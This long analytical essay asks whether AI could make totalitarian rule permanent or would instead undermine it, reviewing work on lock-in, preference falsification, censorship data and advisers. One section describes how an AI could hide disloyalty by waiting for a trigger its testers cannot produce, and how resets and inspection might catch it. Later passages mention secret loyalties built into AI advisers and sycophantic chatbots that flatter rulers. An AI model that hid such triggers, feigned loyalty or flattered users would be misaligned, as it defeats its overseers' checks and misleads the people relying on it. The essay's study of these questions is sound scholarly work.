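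Caplan expected better surveillance to add little to a regime's lifespan. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to the system was closet sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep such sceptics out, drugs that made people docile, and medicine that kept a leader alive indefinitely. He mentioned AI only in a footnote, but an AI official that reliably held the founder's goals would serve the same purposes as all these technologies.

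### One decision-maker for the whole world

If comparison and competition with freer countries weaken totalitarian regimes, a regime should last longer when there are no free countries. Caplan therefore thought a global totalitarian state would be the worst case. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it last, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply correctly than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian superpowers, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could also be quite stable if none of them liberalised or broke up.

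Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply roughly a one in five chance of a single world state. Caplan says these figures are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the two conditional estimates shows that his main worry is world government.

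Nick Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world government or a single machine, as long as nothing can challenge its position at the top. By definition, a singleton faces no threat of foreign intervention and no pressure to keep up with rivals. Many people would welcome some versions. According to the essay *Singleton*, a world government would reduce the risk of nuclear war, allow a single strategy against pandemics and make it at least conceivable to regulate dangerous technologies. *Singleton* also counts a stable, tyrannical world government with mass surveillance as an existential risk, meaning one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

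Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that nobody would be left outside it to provide a safety valve. He also feared that exaggerated alarm about other disasters would persuade people to create one. Bostrom thought a singleton could arise if a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology let one country or bloc subdue the others, but Caplan doubted that anyone could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough.

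Lock-in is harder in a world without a singleton, because competition changes even those who would rather stay the same. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, gives the rise of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased, and probably few people would have chosen that life for humanity if they could have. An immortal dictator with rivals would likewise have to adopt whatever worked or lose to those who did. Assadi names three things that could stop this process: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so great that each power can ignore the rest.

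### Storing a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that AI could bring the whole hazard of such rule ending close to zero. It argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years. It says only a little about how likely anyone is to do this. The argument starts with storing values, then turns to executing them, preventing drift and preventing disruption.

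Writing is a poor way to preserve values, because readers can't ask the writer about cases the text doesn't cover. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have said about a moral problem created by a new technology. An AGI could spend a long time learning exactly what an institution's founders meant, including how they would settle awkward cases, and later generations could start it up and ask it about new ones. If whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) became possible, they could consult the founders themselves. Finnveden and colleagues stress that the stored values could be almost anything, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion or a rule that all decisions be democratic.

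Computers make mistakes too, but repetition can make them extremely rare. Suppose three copies of a system each get an answer wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, and the institution goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies err together:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

With five copies the figure is 0.9%, and with 21 it is about one in 740,000. If the institution keeps its copies far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

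All this depends on errors being independent. Finnveden and colleagues think that is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for larger accidents, such as a meteor hitting a computer and damaging every bit at once. The assumption is much more doubtful for judgements. Copies of one AI model have had the same training, so if one has learned to misread a certain kind of case, they all have, and a trick that fools one will probably fool the others.

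Suppose each copy still errs 10% of the time, but all the copies make the same mistake on 1% of questions. A vote among five copies is then wrong about 1.6% of the time, and adding copies cannot bring that below 1%. If every error is shared, a thousand copies are wrong 10% of the time, just as one copy is. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes only to counter drift that is effectively random, and holding them among systems with slightly different backgrounds. More varied backgrounds would make the errors more independent, but would also give the systems more ways to come to disagree with the founders.

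### Carrying it out without drifting

Stored values have no effect unless someone loyal acts on them, and making an AI loyal in this way requires progress on the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved that problem, but they think an institution seeking permanence would only need to solve an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution would not need to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow, expensive ones and study each thoroughly. The AI's values would not have to match the institution's exactly. A ruler who otherwise faced an endless series of unreliable heirs might prefer handing over once, imperfectly, to an AI that would never need a successor.

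A dominant institution can develop AI slowly and study it carefully, but it may first have to become dominant by racing its rivals with systems that nobody has had time to study. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if AGI spreads widely before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time left to solve it. In that case, they would expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

A loyal system's values might also change. Error correction would not prevent this, because it repairs corrupted memory, and a persuasive argument can change a system's values without corrupting its memory. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, new experience could shift them. The meaning of a goal can also change. An AI told to protect "the nation" would have to decide what that meant if the nation merged with its neighbour.

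Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions, most of which no human government could take:

- For an important decision, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and have them discuss the answer.
- It could frequently reset working systems to a state that it had already tested.
- Where a job needed long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it.
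- Supervisors could inspect a system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Testing might miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal it could recognise but its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Inspecting the system's computations might expose it, if future AI is interpretable enough. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such inspection could make it work. They also note that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be seriously wrong if AI systems have moral status, though that would not stop an unscrupulous ruler.

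If some argument kept leading the copies to reject the founders' values, the institution could refuse to consider it. The institution could then halt philosophy, then technology, then social change in general. Most people would hate to live under such a regime, but it would face far fewer new situations that could make its values drift.

### Holding off everyone else

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and argue that outsiders then couldn't disrupt it. Loyal AI systems would do every essential job, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike or refusing an order. AI systems don't age, and backups would protect them from assassins. Stopping a human ruler from aging would do much less on its own. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if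 he didn't age, presumably because other things would still remove him.

Popular revolt would also become very difficult if the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight chips that together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a 100-fold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely, because it would mainly have to stop them from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for parts of space that it didn't control.

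Natural disasters add very little to the hazard. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has estimated that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation this century. That is about one in a million per year, close to the bottom row of the table. The risk to an AI civilisation could be even lower, because an asteroid or supervolcano would threaten people everywhere mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun and ruins harvests, and machines could run on nuclear power. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world that it couldn't cause in a divided one.

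They call the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption "solid", and those about executing values and preventing drift "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since complete stagnation would be enough for that. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years.

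"Solid" describes only what would happen after most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, or after one power had gained that position alone. Until then, the regime would have rivals, still need some people and use AI it didn't fully understand, so most of the risk it would ever face may come in this early period.

### From ten years to forever

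Nearly everything about human societies has changed over time, which is a reason to doubt that any regime could last indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill takes up this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles into a slot. The comparison is useful only if something could slow history as friction slows the ball, and MacAskill thinks something could. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, or had their plans upset by new technologies and outside rivals. AI might remove each of these causes. New technologies, for example, would stop appearing if society ever discovered everything there was to discover.

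He had used a similar image in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which likens society to molten glass that people can shape until it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

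MacAskill adds several routes to lock-in that don't require a world dictator. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it. If defence became much easier than attack, as it might if people settled other star systems, each power could hold what it had indefinitely. People might also edit their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or their party. And a ruler who designed his subjects could achieve lock-in without totalitarianism, because he could give them a sincere love of the regime and wouldn't have to watch them.

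His idea of "lock-in escape velocity" deals with the dangerous early years. Leaders who can secure only ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. If they have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they have a 35% chance of getting through ten, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If instead their risk of losing power halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing it.

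The table assumes a constant hazard and may therefore overstate how hard it would be for a ruler who keeps learning to stay in power permanently. But his risk has to shrink at every stage. More time in power helps only with dangers he has thought of, and it might even make him complacent.

Finnveden and colleagues give another reason that time could favour lock-in. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, societies should eventually end up in one. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance is 63% within a thousand years and 99% within five thousand. This argument works only if such states exist, which is itself disputed.

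MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects this lasting, though he isn't confident, and he includes many outcomes besides tyranny. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* addresses the narrower danger of lasting totalitarian rule, which it rates as not particularly likely because such a regime would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

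### Decay and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson is not persuaded that an immortal power would keep its values. He argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but people keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI would keep its values separate, where learning couldn't change them.

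Finnveden and colleagues were not responding to Hanson, but their proposals answer part of this objection. They rely on resets, supervision and fresh copies of the original system because they don't assume that a system's values are separate from the rest of it. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them, and a regime run by copies could avoid that. Software decays mostly because the machines and programs around it change while it stays the same. A regime that could keep its surroundings from changing would have less of this problem, but it could do so only if no rival forced it to modernise. Answering Hanson's point about decay therefore depends on answering his point about competition.

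Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce a takeover, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing with one another. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book comes close to explaining a takeover. In it, a single AI improves so fast that it soon outclasses all of humanity, and Hanson has long been sceptical of that. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill relies less on a single AI. He expects that a country or alliance with a small lead could turn it into a decisive advantage if AI progress kept accelerating. The treaties and strong defences he describes would not require a takeover, but the treaties would require each side to verify what the other's AI systems were really built to do, which nobody can do yet.

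Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would not rule forever, because it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also expect any contact with aliens to be billions of years away. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but the limit is too distant to comfort anyone living under the regime.

MacAskill's book recommends a long period of reflection, possibly lasting centuries, before humanity does anything irreversible, along with rules to stop any one country or set of values from crowding out the rest. Hanson's most awkward objection for MacAskill is that any central power strong enough to enforce this could itself freeze values in place. Hanson expects values to converge much faster with such a regulator than without one. MacAskill has since acknowledged that a world government could be unusually persistent because it would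 have no competitors.

### Protecting good institutions

The same tools could protect institutions that most people would want to keep. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in something worse. An institution could resist all changes except those made through processes it had approved in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its AI systems could make a coup impossible and still obey election results. Germany's Article 79 is a written attempt to do part of this, but it depends on people to enforce it.

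MacAskill imagines an AGI that enforces a constitution and consults an untouched copy of its original self whenever the meaning is in doubt. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of guessing what they meant. But later generations might not want the framers' guidance on everything. The Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V prohibited amending that clause in the meantime. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If the framers had made the clause permanent and left a perfectly loyal AGI to enforce it, Congress would still be unable to ban the trade today.

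## The argument that central control undermines itself

People who expect AI to make a ruler's power last assume that more control makes him less likely to lose it in any given year. Several political scientists argue that control also creates dangers for him. People who fear a ruler hide their opinions from him, and the officials he trusts most may know too little to warn him. Those who expect AI to entrench rulers reply that it could discover what people hide and give honest advice.

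### Opinions that people hide

The economist Ronald Wintrobe analysed the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A ruler who punishes critics can't tell whether his supporters are sincere, because loyal and disloyal people praise him in the same words. If he punishes more people, the praise becomes more uniform and he learns even less from it. Wintrobe's dictators respond by overpaying the people they most need, so that even a secret enemy has a lot to lose if the regime falls. That can work for a few hundred generals and ministers, but no ruler can afford to overpay a whole population.

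In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private one. People in his model weigh the rewards and punishments for a public stance against the discomfort of pretending. None of them expects to decide the government's fate alone, so each considers only the personal consequences of speaking out. These become less severe as the opposition grows, so a slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can bring in many more people.

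Iran is his main example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Each person has a revolutionary threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he will join. The table compares three very similar groups of ten people.

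| Protesters each person must see before joining | How many end up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

In the top row, one brave person protests alone. In the middle row, the second person has become slightly bolder, perhaps because the police beat up a friend. She joins, then the third person sees two protesters and joins too, and so on until nine people are in the street, eight of whom have not changed their minds about anything. In the bottom row, the second person is as bold as in the middle row, but the third is a little more cautious, and the protest stops at two.

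A secret policeman who interviewed all three groups the day before would have noticed hardly any difference between them. Knowing their average discontent would not have helped him much either. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe the sociologist Mark Granovetter's earlier example, in which 100 people have thresholds running from 0 to 99 and all of them end up taking part. Yet a group with a much stronger interest in acting can stay at home because nobody will go first.

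Centralised power may make these surprises bigger. Makowsky and Rubin (2013), in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, simulated societies in which people falsified their preferences more as authority became more centralised, and the cascades were larger when people began to reveal their opinions. This result closely matches the self-undermining argument, but it doesn't show that a cascade will come. Another simulation study, *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. Kuran's theory explains why an apparently solid regime can collapse in weeks, but it doesn't provide a way to tell that regime from one that will stay solid for another century.

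### What private monitoring can find out

People who lie in public may still be honest in private messages, searches and purchases. A regime that used AI to read all of these would know much more about public opinion than one that relied on public displays of loyalty. Communist governments tried something similar with secret opinion polls. Czechoslovakia's official polling bulletin, which Kuran cites in *Now out of Never*, warned researchers not to show it even to their friends. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that rulers keep such polls secret because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out too. The Czechoslovak government fell anyway, though its polls were much cruder than AI that could read everyone's messages.

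Surveillance deters people only if they know about it, but once they know that the police read their private messages, they will write them as carefully as they speak in public, and the messages will no longer reveal their honest opinions. Other evidence, such as where people go and whom they meet, is harder to fake. The reply about private monitoring therefore partly succeeds, since a ruler with AI would be much less ignorant than Ceauşescu was.

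He also doesn't need to know everyone's opinion. In the middle row of the table, he could prevent the uprising by arresting the first two people. He could also leave them alone and hide them from the others by deleting videos and closing the square. This would work because people respond only to the protesters they know about. This is probably the best answer to Kuran, and it doesn't depend on AI reading minds.

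It is hard to find a few real threats among millions of people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that every predictive system forces a ruler into a "calibration dilemma", because he has to choose how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. If the threshold is too low, the police harass many harmless people and cause a backlash, and if it is too high, they miss real threats. According to the paper, this produces cycles in which control tightens and then abruptly loosens, with China as the example.

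Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million would start a protest. A system with a low threshold flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which gives the police a list of 900 real instigators and about 100,000 harmless people. With a much higher threshold, the system might wrongly flag only 1,000 people but miss half of the instigators. Any of the 500 it misses could start a cascade, and a wrongful arrest could make someone else bold enough to follow.

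Cheap AI could ease this dilemma. Instead of arresting the 100,000 people on its list, the regime could have a different system examine them more closely. If the second system had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, about 1,000 harmless people and 810 instigators would remain on the list. But two systems trained on the same police records would probably make many of the same mistakes. A ruler with the resources to keep watching people before acting faces a much milder dilemma than one who acts on crude predictions.

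### What a censor's AI learns from

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression also damages the data a regime's AI learns from, a problem he calls the digital dictator's dilemma. Software that detects forbidden opinions needs examples of them, but frightened people stop expressing them. They also invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the forbidden ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so the software has to look for wording it has never seen.

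Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He scored the posts for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used for that purpose, then simulated how well a censor's AI would perform after learning from different data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI performed worse the more repression there had been. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people say things they normally keep to themselves. Farrell reports that more censored data hardly helped, but that posts Chinese speakers had written on Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

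In an earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Margaret Roberts found that censorship can also affect what language software learns. They trained the same kind of software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two versions associated concepts such as democracy and freedom with quite different adjectives. If a government used the Baidu version to measure public opinion, the results would partly reflect its own censorship.

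Yang's simulations are better evidence than most in this debate because they use real posts and a real censor's model. But they measure only how well software recognises sensitive posts, and a government with enough police can survive with mediocre censorship software.

The improvement from Twitter data also supports the counterargument that a regime can get from elsewhere what its own people won't write. Yang accepts much of this. According to the summary of his essay on the "authoritarian data problem", on the Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, autocracies have the advantage because they take valuable data from democracies, while democracies absorb data tainted by repression. But outside data has limits because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, coded speech on Weibo or WeChat may look nothing like political talk on Western platforms. A censor can now start from a general language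 model trained on huge amounts of uncensored text. That probably makes the gap smaller than in Yang's simulations, although new slang would still get past the model for a while.

Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. His result suggests the narrower conclusion that a repressive country can reduce the problem as long as freer countries exist. Caplan thought a world government would be safer from overthrow because its officials could not compare it with anywhere better. But it would have no uncensored neighbour to learn from. It could keep old archives, but these would become less useful as people's language and complaints changed.

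### Errors that feed on themselves

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, Foreign Affairs, 2022) argues that AI could make an autocracy's mistakes worse. Democracies also use biased algorithms, but people harmed by the algorithms can protest and sometimes get them changed. In an autocracy, much of the bias is likely to stay invisible, especially to the leaders who would have to correct it. The article's central claim, quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, is that AI can undermine these regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

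Policing shows how this could happen. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the ruler believes the northern one is disloyal and sends twice as many police there, who then arrest twice as many dissidents. An AI system that learns from the arrest records will rate the north as twice as dangerous and recommend keeping the extra police there or sending more. This appears to confirm the ruler's prejudice independently, so anyone who doubts it must now dispute the data as well as his judgment.

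Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims", but he thought Yang had since supplied evidence for a very similar argument. That evidence concerns distorted data and does not show whether rulers would believe the results and act on them.

The usual reply is that machines can collect information without the career incentives that lead officials to lie. A provincial governor who may lose his job over a failed harvest has a reason to report a good one, but satellite photographs of the fields would show the failure. This reply holds for anything a regime can measure without asking people whose jobs depend on the answer, such as crops, electricity use or traffic. It doesn't hold when officials still supply the numbers, or when the regime wants to know what people would do if they were less afraid.

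AI advisers can also flatter. A Princeton study, discussed in Marcus's *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, found that chatbots that agree too readily with users leave them more certain of wrong beliefs. Although an AI system has no career to protect, its developers do, and they may be afraid to give a leader a system that contradicts him. A sensible ruler could order them to reward accuracy and could check the system's forecasts against events. AI would then help him govern better than his predecessors did, but the rulers who most need accurate advice are often the least likely to ask for it.

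Automation can also remove people who would have noticed a mistake. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the features of AI that strengthen authoritarian power. Taking clerks out of the process stops them from refusing to act on a case, but it also stops them from reporting that the system has confused two people with the same name.

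*The Digital Dilemma* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) discusses the tension between two goals of China's leaders, widely used digital technology and firm political control. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI, according to GZERO Media. GZERO's short preview of his interview gives no reasons for this, but it includes his warning that AI could strengthen surveillance, censorship and crackdowns. A government might use AI effectively against its citizens and still misjudge what the technology will do.

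### Advisers who know too much

"Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why rulers often choose bad advisers on purpose. The better a vizier (a sultan's chief minister) understands the ruler's weaknesses, the better he knows when he would gain from treason. Gehlbach, a political scientist who is extending their work, credits the paper with the first formal model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence.

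Egorov and Sonin developed the idea further in a working paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023). In their model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable, and he then survives only if he takes burdensome precautions. His adviser receives a signal about the danger and can either pass it on or falsely assure him that he is safe.

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in one year out of five. An expert adviser always knows which years these are. A mediocre adviser also recognizes every dangerous year, but he mistakes half of the safe years for dangerous ones, so when he believes there is danger, he is right only a third of the time. If the expert says nothing in a dangerous year, the ruler is certain to fall and his challenger will reward the expert. If the mediocre adviser says nothing when he believes there is danger, there is a two in three chance that the ruler survives, finds out and punishes him.

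Let loyalty be worth 1 to the adviser, and let punishment cost him 2. The expert will betray the ruler for any reward R greater than 1. The mediocre adviser will do it only if

(1/3) × R − (2/3) × 2 > 1, or R > 7.

A challenger must offer the mediocre adviser seven times as much. This makes the adviser more loyal, but the ruler takes costly precautions in three years out of five when he needs them in only one of the five.

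A ruler who has persecuted his opponents can expect them to treat him harshly if they win, so he cares more about loyalty and appoints less competent advisers, whose bad advice leads to bad policy. Egorov and Sonin cite other studies that confirm the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but they mention Franco as an exception. He brought in able technocrats about twenty years into his rule, and their reforms laid the foundation for Spain's economic boom.

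An AI adviser could end this trade-off, because no challenger could offer it a better job. Within the model, R would be zero, and the ruler could have an expert who never betrayed him. The entrenchment side's reply is strongest here, provided that the system is aligned with the ruler. If he can't check that himself, he has to trust whoever trained it, and that person could betray him much as the vizier could. As the ruler relied more on the system, a secret loyalty built into it would become more valuable to his rivals.

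### Guards who could take over

The guardianship dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. It led to both Ben Ali's small army and the Egyptian army's businesses. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that the problem is less widespread than it seems, because a general who seizes power inherits the enemies the army was supposed to fight. A serious threat can therefore make a coup less attractive.

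Machines that obeyed orders would have no ambition to rule, so the dilemma would no longer apply to ordinary soldiers, but it would still apply to whoever could give the orders. A rebellious general has to win over other commanders and hope that their troops obey, whereas someone who stole an automated army's command codes might control all of it within minutes.

A ruler could guard against theft of the codes by requiring three of five trusted people to approve any order. But any three of them could then use the army against him, so he would again have to satisfy a winning coalition, though a very small one. If he kept the codes to himself, nobody could outvote him, but his sudden death would leave the army with no commander. Finnveden and colleagues would solve this by leaving control to a loyal AI, which works only if the ruler can be sure of its loyalty before he gives it the army.

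No ruler has reached that point yet. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how control in China still depends on neighbourhood committees, party officials, local police and surveillance staff. They can misreport what they see, and many of them would have to cooperate in any large crackdown.

### Governing badly and losing power

A regime can make terrible decisions without falling. Egorov and Sonin list some regimes that fell after such decisions and others that survived. General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war and soon lost office, and Argentina's military regime fell not long afterwards. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a mass famine and nearly ended his pre-eminence, but the Communist Party still rules China. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after his army's defeat in Kuwait. Egorov and Sonin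 expected the invasion of Ukraine to bring down Putin's regime "with a high probability", but he was still in office more than two years after they wrote that.

Their model makes the same distinction. The ruler loses power only if he is vulnerable and also chooses the wrong policy. Ignorance makes wrong policies more likely, but if nobody is strong enough to challenge him, his mistakes harm his subjects rather than him. AI could reduce his vulnerability much more than it improved his judgement. He would then govern badly, as in the self-undermining argument, but this would not end his rule.

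Foreign rivals could end a dictator's rule if his mistakes left the country too far behind, but as Caplan pointed out, a world government would have no rivals.

Kuran's own mathematics shows why even a successful cascade might not be enough. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, a government's position depends on collective sentiment:

Y = Σ wᵢyᵢ,

where yᵢ is 0 if person i publicly supports the government and 1 if he supports the opposition, and wᵢ is that person's share of influence. A lieutenant in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote village. Communist governments fell in 1989 partly because the crowds included, or won over, people whose cooperation the state needed. Suppose instead that the few people who control the machines have 90% of the influence and everyone else shares the remaining 10%. If nine out of ten ordinary people join the opposition and none of the controllers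 do, Y rises only to 0.09. The ruler would finally learn what his people thought of him, and he could probably afford to ignore it.

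## The argument that technology spreads power, and the argument for a balance

A ruler can ignore an angry public if his side alone has capable AI. People who expect technology to spread power doubt that he could keep others from getting it. Computing keeps getting cheaper, companies sell AI to anyone who can pay, and some publish their models for free. If most citizens and most countries end up with capable AI, premise 4 of the argument for rule by a few is false.

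### Cheap tools for citizens

The political scientist Larry Diamond made an early case for this view in *Liberation Technology* (2010). He used the term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom, but he was thinking mainly of phones and the internet. In Malaysia, the ruling coalition controlled the main newspapers and broadcasters, but the online newspaper *Malaysiakini* could report what they left out. Phones also help protesters agree on a time and place within hours, and a video of a crowded public square could start one of Kuran's cascades.

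Diamond warned that governments can use the same tools to watch and censor people, and he thought people and organisations, not the technology, would decide who won. Even *Malaysiakini* depended on the Malaysian government keeping its promise not to censor the internet, which it had made to attract investment from foreign technology companies.

AI could also do work for citizens that few of them have time for, such as reading through official records. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists built in 2016 to examine the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. He also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. They gained about as much as people do from an ordinary internet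 search, so the experiment is better evidence that AI does no harm here than that it gives citizens a new advantage.

Page's hopeful scenario, "power to the people", requires AI agents that serve whoever is using them. If a few companies could slant the answers everybody's assistant gives, millions of people would be less independent than they seemed. Rosie, too, is useful only if parliament publishes its expenses and someone acts on what the program finds.

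His bad scenario is a universal version of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Near its end, the Stasi had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million people, or about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. AI agents could do the same work for a fraction of the cost. Both scenarios rely on agents becoming cheap enough for citizens and the government to use them to watch each other.

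### Choosing technologies that protect people

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues that people can influence this contest by choosing what to build. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation or democracy. His examples include air filters, early detection of new diseases, software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and systems that let users with different political views add corrections to misleading posts.

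On this view, defence matters to liberty because frightened people accept a strong protector. Everyone needs a lord or a large state when attack is easy, but small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons a great deal of power and survived among much larger neighbours partly because mountains are hard to invade.

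A vaccine or an air filter may arrive too late if AI advances very fast. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin therefore added two measures. One is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop harmful AI. The other, reserved for an emergency, would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permit each week. The permit would cleverly cover every machine or none, so no government could stop its rivals' computers and keep its own running. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had built computers without the chip, and a country that could hide a data centre would gain enormously from a pause that stopped everyone else.

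Openly released models spread AI more directly. A developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable computers can then run, study and alter the model without the developer seeing what they ask it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that this lets more people decide how AI should behave, allows outsiders to inspect it and reduces market concentration. They ask critics to show the marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to estimate this. Models have become much more capable since then, and a developer that discovers a danger after release can't recall the copies.

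Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had just released a large open model, argued instead in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that large institutions would run open models on a greater scale than criminals could, and so keep smaller bad actors in check. That may be right, but the same advantage in scale weakens the claim that open models protect citizens from large institutions. A dissident might run one copy of a model while an interior ministry runs ten million. An open model that lags too far behind the best closed one also does little to restrain whoever has the closed model.

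### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Wider access to a tool makes people safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers, and which side it helps more can change as the tool improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, extra effort by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

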